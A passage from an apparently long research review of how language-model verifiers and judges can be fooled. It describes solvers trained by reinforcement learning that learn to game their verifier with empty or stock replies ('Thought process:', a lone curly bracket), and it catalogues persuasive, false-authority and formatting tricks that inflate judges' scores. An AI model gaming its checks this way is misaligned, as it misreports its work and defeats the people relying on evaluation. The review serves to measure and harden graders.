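If several strong verifiers appear to fail on the same items, the edit may have changed which answer is correct, and the tester should solve those items again by hand. Some planted errors also do no real damage. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases and found 10 in which the change had little negative effect. A judge that finds nothing wrong with such an item is scored as fooled even though its verdict is reasonable.

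Another mistake is to count replies without a readable verdict as rejections, which makes a verifier look more robust. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 of 200 tampered wrong answers and appears to reject the other 110, but 30 of those apparent rejections are garbled replies. It then accepted 90 of the 170 answers it judged, or 53%, not 45%. Testers should report missing verdicts separately. They can detect them by checking whether the accept and reject verdicts add up to fewer than the number of items.

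Whether missing verdicts count as failures can change which verification method looks better. When Sheshanarayana and Goli grouped several of an agent's operations into one, verifiers that judged directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases they had first judged correctly, and no verdict in 0.7%. Verifiers that reviewed their judgment in a second stage gave a wrong verdict in 9.4% and no verdict in 39.9%. The two-stage method looks better if missing verdicts are ignored, but much worse if they count as failures.

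Mazdarani and Toxtli count malformed replies as incorrect, so their false rejection rates may include some. Malformed replies can explain only a small part of Qwen3-14B's 83.9% false rejection rate on valid unusual solutions. The model judged the final answer correctly for 90.3% of these solutions, so at most 9.7% of its replies to them can have been wholly unreadable.

Testers also sometimes treat the result from one prompt as a property of the model. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same explanations with two prompts, one for an overall assessment and one that listed the kinds of error to look for. The model's verdicts on whether an explanation contained errors differed between the prompts in 58% of cases. Differences this large can produce contradictory published results for the same model. Running the untampered and tampered sets with several reasonable prompts shows whether the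 effect of the attack depends on the wording.

Finally, a higher score doesn't always change the verdict. If a verifier marks answers out of 10 and accepts those with at least 7, tampering can raise a wrong answer's score from 2 to 5 without getting it accepted. A rise in the average score with no change in the number of acceptances is a sign of this. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports attack success and score changes separately, which avoids confusing the two.

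## Empty and formulaic answers, and how training finds them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier. The verifier had the reference answer to every question, but it kept rewarding the model's replies even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only the opening of a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

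The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The verifier marked about 90% of the replies as correct, although they contained no answer to compare with the reference.

### How training finds a loophole

The model didn't need to know anything about the verifier to learn to stop after its opening words. A solver's replies vary at random, and occasionally one stops there. If the verifier accepts it, training reinforces it like any other accepted reply, so more such replies appear in the next round and earn more rewards.

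Whether a stock phrase spreads depends on how often the solver's honest attempts succeed. Suppose the verifier accepts the phrase on 60% of questions. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the phrase earns three times as much reward, so training favours it. If they succeed 80% of the time, the phrase earns less and becomes rarer.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed this effect of difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct either on hard problems, which it had solved in one or two of eight attempts, or on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. The solver learned to exploit the verifier in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted stock phrase is often the only accepted reply in its group, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem.

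The solver also has to produce the phrase often enough for training to reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = replies per training step × share of replies that use the phrase × share of those that the verifier accepts

In one run, the solver wrote 256 replies per step. About 2.1% claimed that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the verifier accepted 61% of these, for an exposure of 3.3 accepted replies per step. Another 0.6% claimed that unnamed theorems proved the answer. The verifier accepted 90% of those, but their exposure was 1.4. The solver exploited the claim about algorithms first.

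In all 12 runs with exploitation, the phrase with the highest exposure was the first to take over. The verifier's acceptance rate alone predicted the right phrase in six of those runs, and how often the solver used each phrase predicted it in two. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the successful phrase, the solver exploited a different one only 10 to 20 steps later than in the original runs.

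These runs show which loophole comes to dominate, but not how often one appears naturally. The small solver almost never wrote stock phrases on its own (19 times in 174,760 replies), so the researchers had planted them in its earlier training. In three runs without planted phrases, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

Unlike an ordinary wrong answer, a stock phrase can also work on every question. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that exploitation increased when a verifier accepted the same wrong output across more questions. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. With one shared model, rewarding the phrase on one question also makes it more likely on the others.

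Some loopholes do limited damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied simple tasks in which the researchers chose the checker's errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the solver's final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead rewarded the opener "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The solver didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

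### Ten replies without an answer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether other verifiers had the same weakness by submitting ten replies with no content to questions from five benchmarks. Four replies were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", with "Solution" also in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Every verifier had the reference answer. The prompt for general-purpose models also told them to say no if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

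The table gives each verifier's average false acceptance rate over all ten replies and five benchmarks, and its highest rate for any single reply on any single benchmark. For comparison, the last column shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human-checked labels. The bottom three verifiers are models trained specifically to compare answers with a reference.

| Verifier | Average false acceptance | Worst false acceptance | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
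|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were equally good at judging ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty ones. A low average acceptance rate for empty answers can also hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier usually rejected most of these answers, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

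Qwen2.5-72B was the verifier in the failed training run. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it accepted "Solution" slightly more often than "Thought process:" (82% against 79%), yet "Thought process:" became dominant in training. The comparison is rough because the benchmark and training questions differed, but it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that the verifier's acceptance rate alone doesn't determine which phrase becomes dominant.

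The rate for a single model also varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from many school and university subjects | 10.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Open-ended reasoning questions | 20.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.5% | 17.6% | 4.7% |
| High-school competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.5% | 6.3% | 25.6% |
| AIME problems | 3.6% | 0.4% | 28.2% |

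Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space as an answer on the first benchmark, but it did so for 57.7% of the MATH problems. A test of general knowledge alone would have made it look almost perfectly robust. GPT-4o and o1 had their lowest acceptance rates on AIME, where Claude did worst, so no single benchmark is the hardest for every verifier.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that some models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own result instead of with the reply. They noticed Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes doing this. If the reference matches the model's result, the model accepts the reply, whatever it contains. Removing the question from the prompt sharply reduced false acceptance by two Qwen models on mathematics, which supports this explanation. The explanation is less complete for Claude. Grade-school problems are the easiest of the three mathematics sets to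 solve, so Claude should accept many empty answers to them, but it accepted far fewer than it did for competition problems. It may solve the question itself only when the problem looks difficult.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) begins with the opposite error, the rejection of correct answers. A program that compares final answers by fixed rules is almost always right when it accepts a mathematical answer, but it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. One checker rejected "45°" because the reference was "π/4", the same angle in radians.

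The researchers tested three of these checkers on answers from a strong open solver. On average, the checkers accepted 86% of the correct answers to mathematics problems. On a broader set of science questions, they accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of correct answers. The checkers also rejected correct answers more often when the solver was stronger, partly because stronger solvers could answer questions whose answers had more complicated forms.

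A language model can recognise more of these equivalent forms, so Huang and colleagues trained one as a verifier. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, judge solvers' answers to 1,000 questions. They kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's and trained the model on about 20,000 of them. Among answers that a rule-based checker had failed to accept, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. The share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

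The researchers then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B. A rule-based checker judged each reply first, and the verifier judged only the replies that the checker had rejected. To detect exploitation, the researchers regularly had GPT-4o judge replies to 1,000 training questions and compared its verdicts with the training reward. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose suddenly while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply. Qwen2.5-7B had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long strings of random characters. The rule-based checker did not prevent this, because every reply it rejected went on to the weaker verifier.

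The same thing happened with two other sets of training questions. Each score in the table comes from the best point in a run, so the scores for the fine-tuned verifier don't show the full extent of the collapse.

| Training questions | Score before training | Rule-based checker alone | With General-Verifier | With the fine-tuned verifier | Exploitation visible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | about 450 iterations |
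| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | about 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about 200 |

In the last case, even the best version of the solver scored slightly lower than the untrained model. On DeepScaleR, the verifier without fine-tuning produced the best result, 57.3, and the solver didn't exploit it. The solver didn't visibly exploit General-Verifier in these runs either.

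GPT-4o's judgments may understate the damage. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o also accepts some empty replies, and such replies made up a growing share of the replies it judged.

One of the verifier's written explanations shows how a bracket could pass. The reference answer was 0.3 and the solver's answer was "{". The verifier read the bracket as the start of a set, copied in the reference to describe the answer as "{0.3}", and concluded that a set containing only 0.3 was equivalent to 0.3. This mistake was possible because the verifier had the reference. Without it, the verifier would have had to work out the 0.3 itself.

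### Thirteen patterns on 471 problems

Huang and colleagues next tested 16 verifiers directly. They collected 13 kinds of hacking pattern, including the symbols and random characters that their solver had found. Others were bare words such as "Correct", claims that the answer was right, verdicts in unusual lettering and text that imitated instructions to the grader. For each of 471 mathematics problems, they randomly chose one reply of each kind and asked each verifier whether it matched the reference answer.

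| Verifier | Average of 13 patterns | Symbols | Random characters | Unsupported claims of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 18.8% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% |
| General-Verifier | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
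| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

After fine-tuning, the small DeepSeek model accepted 11 of the 13 patterns more often. The largest increase was for imitation system messages, from 1.7% to 32.5%. The model became better at rejecting random characters and repeated words.

The fine-tuning method is a likely reason. Both the training examples and the test that showed the improvement were judgments of a strong solver's answers. Neither would have contained many empty replies, so a verifier could do well on both without learning to reject them. The fine-tuning also rewarded the model for recognizing when expressions that look different are equal. That helps it match "45°" with "π/4", but it may also make it more likely to match "0.3" with a bracket.

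Higher accuracy doesn't have to reduce robustness. xVerify-3B, which was also trained to verify answers, was more accurate than Huang and colleagues' verifier and much harder to fool. Accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a verifier treats replies that no honest solver would give.

The two versions of the DeepSeek model also received different prompts. The original was given only the reference and the reply, with an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned version was also given the question, but no instruction about nonsense. Either difference could have raised its false acceptance rate, so the increase from 12.3% to 18.8% can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. The set-up can matter a lot. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of Zhao and colleagues' empty replies when the prompt included the question, but only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues'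 patterns when it didn't. The attacks and other details also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

Lyu and colleagues compared the same two verifiers in new training runs. The fine-tuned version was again more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) and easier to exploit. It accepted the curly bracket on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, solvers exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three. These results confirm the pattern, but the two verifiers still had different prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the fine-tuning.

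The new runs help explain why the original verifier survived Huang and colleagues' training despite its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspected that their solver wasn't strong enough to exploit those weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest, more specifically, that the solver probably didn't write the accepted strings often enough to be rewarded for them steadily. A solver that wrote them more often could still have broken the verifier.

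### Does written reasoning make a verifier easier to fool?

xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the other verifiers in Huang and colleagues' test write out their reasoning first. The researchers offer two explanations for its robustness. Misleading text can steer the written reasoning, and a verifier that writes none gives an attacker less to influence. They also argue that training a model only to classify answers as correct or incorrect teaches it to ignore superficial features.

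Zhao and colleagues used their ten empty replies to test four models, both with and without reasoning before the verdict. If reasoning were the main weakness, a model should be easier to fool when it reasons first.

| Verifier | Average false acceptance, direct verdict | Average false acceptance, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | about 41% |
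| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | about 69% |

Written reasoning made only one of the four models easier to fool overall. The effect on that model was large, especially for grade-school mathematics, where its false acceptance rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. On the same problems, reasoning also raised the rates of both larger models to more than 95%. In the reasoning condition, the verdict was the majority of five attempts, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning is not enough to make a verifier robust, because models that gave only a direct yes or no still accepted up to 80.6% of the empty replies on average.

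The results better fit the argument about training. Multi-sub RM and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B are versions of the same model, and both give direct verdicts. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 examples of correct and incorrect verdicts, and it accepted 1.1% of the empty replies, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version. Their prompts differed somewhat, so this isn't a perfect comparison either. Huang and colleagues' own verifier was also trained in verification, but it learned to write full explanations and became easier to fool. Verification training may help most when it concentrates on the verdict. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same judgments, one with verdicts alone and the other with written explanations, and giving both the same prompt.

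xVerify also remained robust when used in training. Huang and colleagues trained a solver with xVerify-3B for 550 steps, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. Lyu and colleagues used the smaller xVerify-0.5B and found no exploitation in any run, even though they had taught the solver to produce all the stock phrases.

### Tests with newer models

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) showed that an automatic search can find many more strings of this kind. The study also tested Zhao and colleagues' ten replies on newer open models and measured the share of problems on which at least one reply succeeded. On the MATH problems, the share was 82.9% for Qwen3-30B, 68.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 60.7% for the small Gemma 3 4B. On grade-school problems, it was above 90% for all three. These figures are higher than the average success rate of a single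 reply because they allow ten attempts.

The specialised verifiers General-Verifier and Omni-Judge accepted almost none of the ten replies on mathematics, although Zhao and colleagues had recorded acceptance rates as high as 87.0% and 49.4% for them. Such a large difference for the same models and replies suggests that how a tester presents an answer and reads the verdict can determine the result.

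Li and colleagues also trained a solver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without giving it any examples of successful attacks, using Qwen3-30B as the verifier. The verifier accepted at least 200 wrong replies out of 8,000 in five of ten runs on MATH problems and in three of ten runs on grade-school problems. About 88% of the wrong replies it accepted were empty. A larger, 7-billion-parameter solver solved more problems and exploited the verifier less, with between 96 and 191 false acceptances in each of three runs.

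General-Verifier had rejected nearly all of the ten fixed replies, but all five runs collapsed when it assigned the rewards. The solver learned to submit solutions that broke off before reaching an answer. General-Verifier then made up an answer while judging them and approved it, a weakness that a test with a fixed list of empty replies would have missed. As with the curly bracket, the verifier supplied what the solver had left out.

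Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 on a list of 14 strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the curly bracket on 84.7% of problems but rejected the other strings almost every time. Its average over the 14 strings is only about 6%, but one string that works is enough for a solver to exploit during training. Both studies cover only open models, so they don't show how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would respond.

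Training can also find less obvious loopholes. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the verifier wrongly accepted them. Adding a check of the output's style stopped this.

A loophole doesn't have to produce strange text, either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained solvers to answer medical questions while a verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of newly awarded credit that a panel of stronger models judged undeserved grew from about 39% to roughly 65%. The solver's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score was still rising at the end of training.

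## Wrong answers made to look credible

The baker has 86 rolls left, and an attacker wants the verifier to accept 96. The attacker can keep the wrong answer and its working and change only how they look.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented citation | "See Moreno, *Practical Arithmetic* (2019), p. 41." |
| Expert approval | "A mathematics teacher has checked this solution." |
| Majority claim | "Nine out of ten people who tried this problem got 96." |
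| Confident wording | "The answer is unquestionably 96." |
| Added length | Several more sentences that repeat the same steps |
| Polished formatting | Headings, typeset equations and a box around 96 |

In most studies of these changes, a model scores one answer or picks the better of two, and researchers call a model in this role a judge. The judge doesn't rule an answer correct or incorrect, so a changed score or preference isn't necessarily a false acceptance.

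### Isolating the effect of presentation

As in the test of the teacher's endorsement, the tester uses matched pairs, each made of two copies of an answer that differ only in the feature under test. The tester also has the plain copy judged twice to see how often verdicts change by chance.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this method for an early catalogue of 12 biases in language-model judges. The models are long out of date, but the results show why it matters to repeat the test with unchanged answers. ChatGPT made the same choice again in 90.6% of cases when nothing had changed, but in only 66.2% when one answer had gained a fake citation. For GPT-4-Turbo, the figures were 85.6% and 84.6%, so chance could explain nearly all of its changed choices.

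A tester can easily add an endorsement without changing the answer. Rewriting an answer in a confident tone or tripling its length can add or remove a step, so the tester has to check the content again. Any extra sentence might affect the judge, whatever it claims. To control for this, the tester can make a third copy of the answer with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in place of the endorsement.

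### Persuasion in graded mathematics

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks. They added persuasive language to the solutions and had 14 models score them from 0 to 5. The judges were GPT, Llama and Qwen models from 2025 or earlier.

The table covers the four judges that the paper discusses in most detail: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Qwen2.5 models. With six benchmarks, that makes 24 cases for each technique.

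| Technique | What the added sentence does | Cases with a higher score | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar solutions before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair marks in return for the writer's effort | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Tells the judge that approval suits its role as a logical model | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
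| Authority | Claims that a mathematics expert checked the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that 93% of people agree | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship and effort | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report the average for cases where a technique succeeded, which makes every technique look effective. Across all cases, majority claims and appeals to pity lowered scores slightly. Majority claims lowered GPT-4o's scores by 2.6% to 6.5% on all six benchmarks, and authority claims lowered them on five.

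The increases are small in absolute terms. A 3.2% rise on a score of 3.5 is about 0.1 points, and the largest increase for these four judges was 8.0%. Among the other ten, the very small Llama 3.2 1B was an extreme exception. The average score it gave on one set of competition problems rose from 3.07 to 4.69 after an authority claim.

Both models scored the wrong solutions generously even without persuasion. GPT-4o gave them an average of 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them 3.9 to 4.4. Some of those points may be legitimate partial credit, because the prompt asked about clarity and completeness as well as correctness. The study set no pass mark, so it doesn't show how many more wrong answers would pass with persuasion. It also didn't test correct solutions, whose scores might have risen just as much with the same persuasive sentences.

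With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the consistency claim alone raised scores by an average of 2.4% and the identity claim alone by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This was the most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair probably has a smaller effect.

The researchers also warned Qwen2.5-14B to ignore attempts at persuasion. On the one benchmark where they tested this, the warning weakened some techniques, including consistency, but didn't stop identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports something similar for five open models. When the experimenters padded one candidate with extra words, 30% to 55% of the judges' explanations under the standard prompt echoed that cue.

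### When a false authority raised accuracy

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models trained to reason at length are harder to mislead. It compares DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama trained to reason in the same way with three ordinary models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

The judges worked on eight sets of 100 items. In four sets, they chose between two responses, one of which human annotators had preferred. In the other four, they picked the correct answer to an exam question from ten options. The researchers then added a false majority claim or a false authority in support of a wrong option. The table gives the five models' average accuracy before and after each change.

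| Items | Majority claim | Authority claim |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: Emerton (mixed tasks) | 73% → 35% | 66% → 74% |
| Preferences: Orca (academic help) | 72% → 46% | 71% → 73% |
| Preferences: Py (programming) | 76% → 57% | 75% → 74% |
| Preferences: Truthy (factual accuracy) | 64% → 47% | 65% → 64% |
| Exam: mathematics | 57% → 53% | 61% → 47% |
| Exam: chemistry | 50% → 50% | 55% → 39% |
| Exam: history | 73% → 71% | 68% → 51% |
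| Exam: psychology | 79% → 77% | 77% → 66% |

Reasoning gave uneven protection. After an authority claim, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 94% to 91% in mathematics but from 69% to 52% in history. A majority claim cut its accuracy on the Emerton set from 73% to 37%.

Surprisingly, scores on the Emerton set rose eight points when an authority claim supported the wrong answer. GPT-4o gained 14 points and DeepSeek-R1 gained 13. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt a judge to check the answer more thoroughly.

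If so, the citation should help most when there is a fact to check, but accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points in all four exam subjects. This comparison isn't decisive, because the claims were worded differently. In the paper's preference example, a book reference follows the answer, while in its exam example, a Harvard professor says which answer is correct.

Much of the apparent gain may come from an unusually low starting point. The paper measured accuracy on untampered Emerton items in four experiments, with averages of 66%, 69%, 73% and 75%, and the authority test happened to have the lowest. GPT-4o's accuracy was 80% after the authority claim, but it also reached 80% in another experiment without tampering. DeepSeek-R1's 81% after the claim is harder to explain by a low starting point, because its four untampered results ranged from 67% to 73%.

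Another test in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation for the rest. The researchers added irrelevant sentences, such as one about an answer going hiking at the weekend. When they added these to the wrong option, average accuracy on Emerton rose by nine points, about as much as with the false authority. An out-of-place addition may make a response look worse, which matters when the task is to choose the better response. In the paper's example of a false citation, both responses give the same answer, so checking that answer wouldn't separate them.

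Results from newer models also provide little evidence that pressure improves judgment. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks and found that when pressure changed a judge's verdict, it tended to do more harm than good.

### Citations on true and false claims

A test with both true and false claims can distinguish careful checking from general suspicion. Careful checking should reduce errors on both, while suspicion should reduce errors on false claims but increase them on true ones.

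*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces such a test, AuthorityBench, with 220,564 prompts covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The prompts combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in equal numbers, and each claim also appears without a citation. The researchers compared seven models on a balanced subset of about 15,000 prompts. The table shows the error rates of the four newest models on true claims.

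| Model | No citation | Fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 6.5 points), GPT 5.4 mini and the older Llama 3.1 8B (by 13.9 points). Khurana and colleagues suggest that the citation led these models to check the claims more closely. But the same models also had the largest increases in errors on true claims, of 15 to 22 points, which fits better with a general tendency to reject claims. Both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made up to 4.6 points more errors on false claims, and DeepSeek V3.2 showed no clear change.

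These error rates measure how often responses contained a hallucination, meaning made-up or false content, not how accurately the models verified claims. The models wrote free-form responses, and another model, Qwen3-8B, checked each one for hallucinations using the true label and details of the source. A response that correctly accepted a true claim could still count as an error if it added a false detail, so the rates on true claims aren't false rejection rates.

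The paper also states that true claims with fabricated citations produced the most errors in every model, but its figures contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42.2% of false claims without a citation and 24.1% of true claims with a fabricated one. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 19.4% and 16.3%.

An invented paper had about the same effect whether the cited journal was obscure or famous. A person's rank can matter much more. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added one-line endorsements to multiple-choice questions. Without an endorsement, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student supposedly favoured a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised accuracy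 by 38.1 points, a gain the model would lose if it ignored all endorsements.

Mammen and colleagues tested how models answer questions, not how they verify answers. They also read each choice from the model's output probabilities, so even the reasoning models could not reason before answering. A verifier that reasons before its verdict might rely less on the endorsement.

### A wrong answer with a citation against a plain right one

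Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested newer judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. A Llama model rewrote the wrong answers with invented academic support, a tone of certainty or textbook-style formatting. It also made the correct answers casual, hesitant or plain. There were 500 pairs for each kind of change, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

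| Judge | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

These aren't strictly matched pairs, because both answers changed at once and the paper gives no accuracy for the original answers, so the drop due to presentation is unknown. The comparison between authority and confidence is still useful because both sets of questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Question difficulty alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so much worse with citations. Invented evidence seems harder to dismiss than a confident tone.

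Yin and colleagues tried two remedies that require no training. One is a warning in the prompt that describes the bias before the judge sees the answers. The other, self-debiasing, has three steps:

1. The judge picks an answer as usual.
2. The same model reviews that choice and explains whether a named bias influenced it.
3. The judge reads the review and decides again.

Self-debiasing raised the result in 20 of 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases. For authority, however, the warning worked better:

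| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Of the 106 authority pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. In its reviews, the model often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that the choice was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

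The paper's example of this failure is a doubtful test item. The question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. Wakefield's paper is real, though later retracted, and it alleged the link with vaccination that the supposedly wrong answer gives. The review concluded that a judge could pick that answer because it fits the question's wording, which assumes that Wakefield's paper confirmed something.

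Claude Opus 4.6 didn't defend a choice just because the prompt attributed it to the same model, which is encouraging for self-verification. When the prompt instead attributed the choice to a different model, the final result changed by at most 0.8 percentage points for any of the seven biases. The choice came from Claude in both cases, so this doesn't show whether an independent model would catch more errors.

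The gains from both remedies have another possible explanation. In every authority pair, only the wrong answer had a citation, so a judge that always chose the answer without one would score 100%. The warning may therefore have taught the judges to distrust citations rather than to check claims. Pairs in which the correct answer has a genuine citation would distinguish between these explanations.

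Hwang and colleagues' warning was less effective, but it was a general instruction to an older and smaller model, while Yin and colleagues described the specific bias. Wang and colleagues also named the biases in their prompt, which raised average accuracy on the chemistry questions with false authorities from 39% to 53%, close to the 55% without tampering.

### Length and formatting

Formatting rarely led Yin and colleagues' judges to choose a wrong answer, but many judges strongly prefer formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown exceeded the share in which it preferred plain prose by 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4,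 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

The two results are compatible. Answers with the same content differ only in appearance, but a judge that can tell right from wrong has a better basis for choosing. Formatting may therefore help an attacker most on questions the verifier can't check, though neither study tested this directly.

Models differ in their preference for longer answers. Soumik also tested answers expanded to almost three times their length without being improved. On the same scale, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer answer by 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it covers, but it used a different measure on a single benchmark and warns against generalising.

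Extra length can also get a correct answer rejected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models, which score answers for use in training, could choose correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older type of model, picked it 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Padding a wrong answer could therefore make one reward model more likely to choose it and another less likely, and a test that averages over several models could miss both effects.

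## Errors planted in the reasoning

An attacker can also put one false step into a sound solution. Unlike added citations, endorsements or formatting, this changes the reasoning itself.

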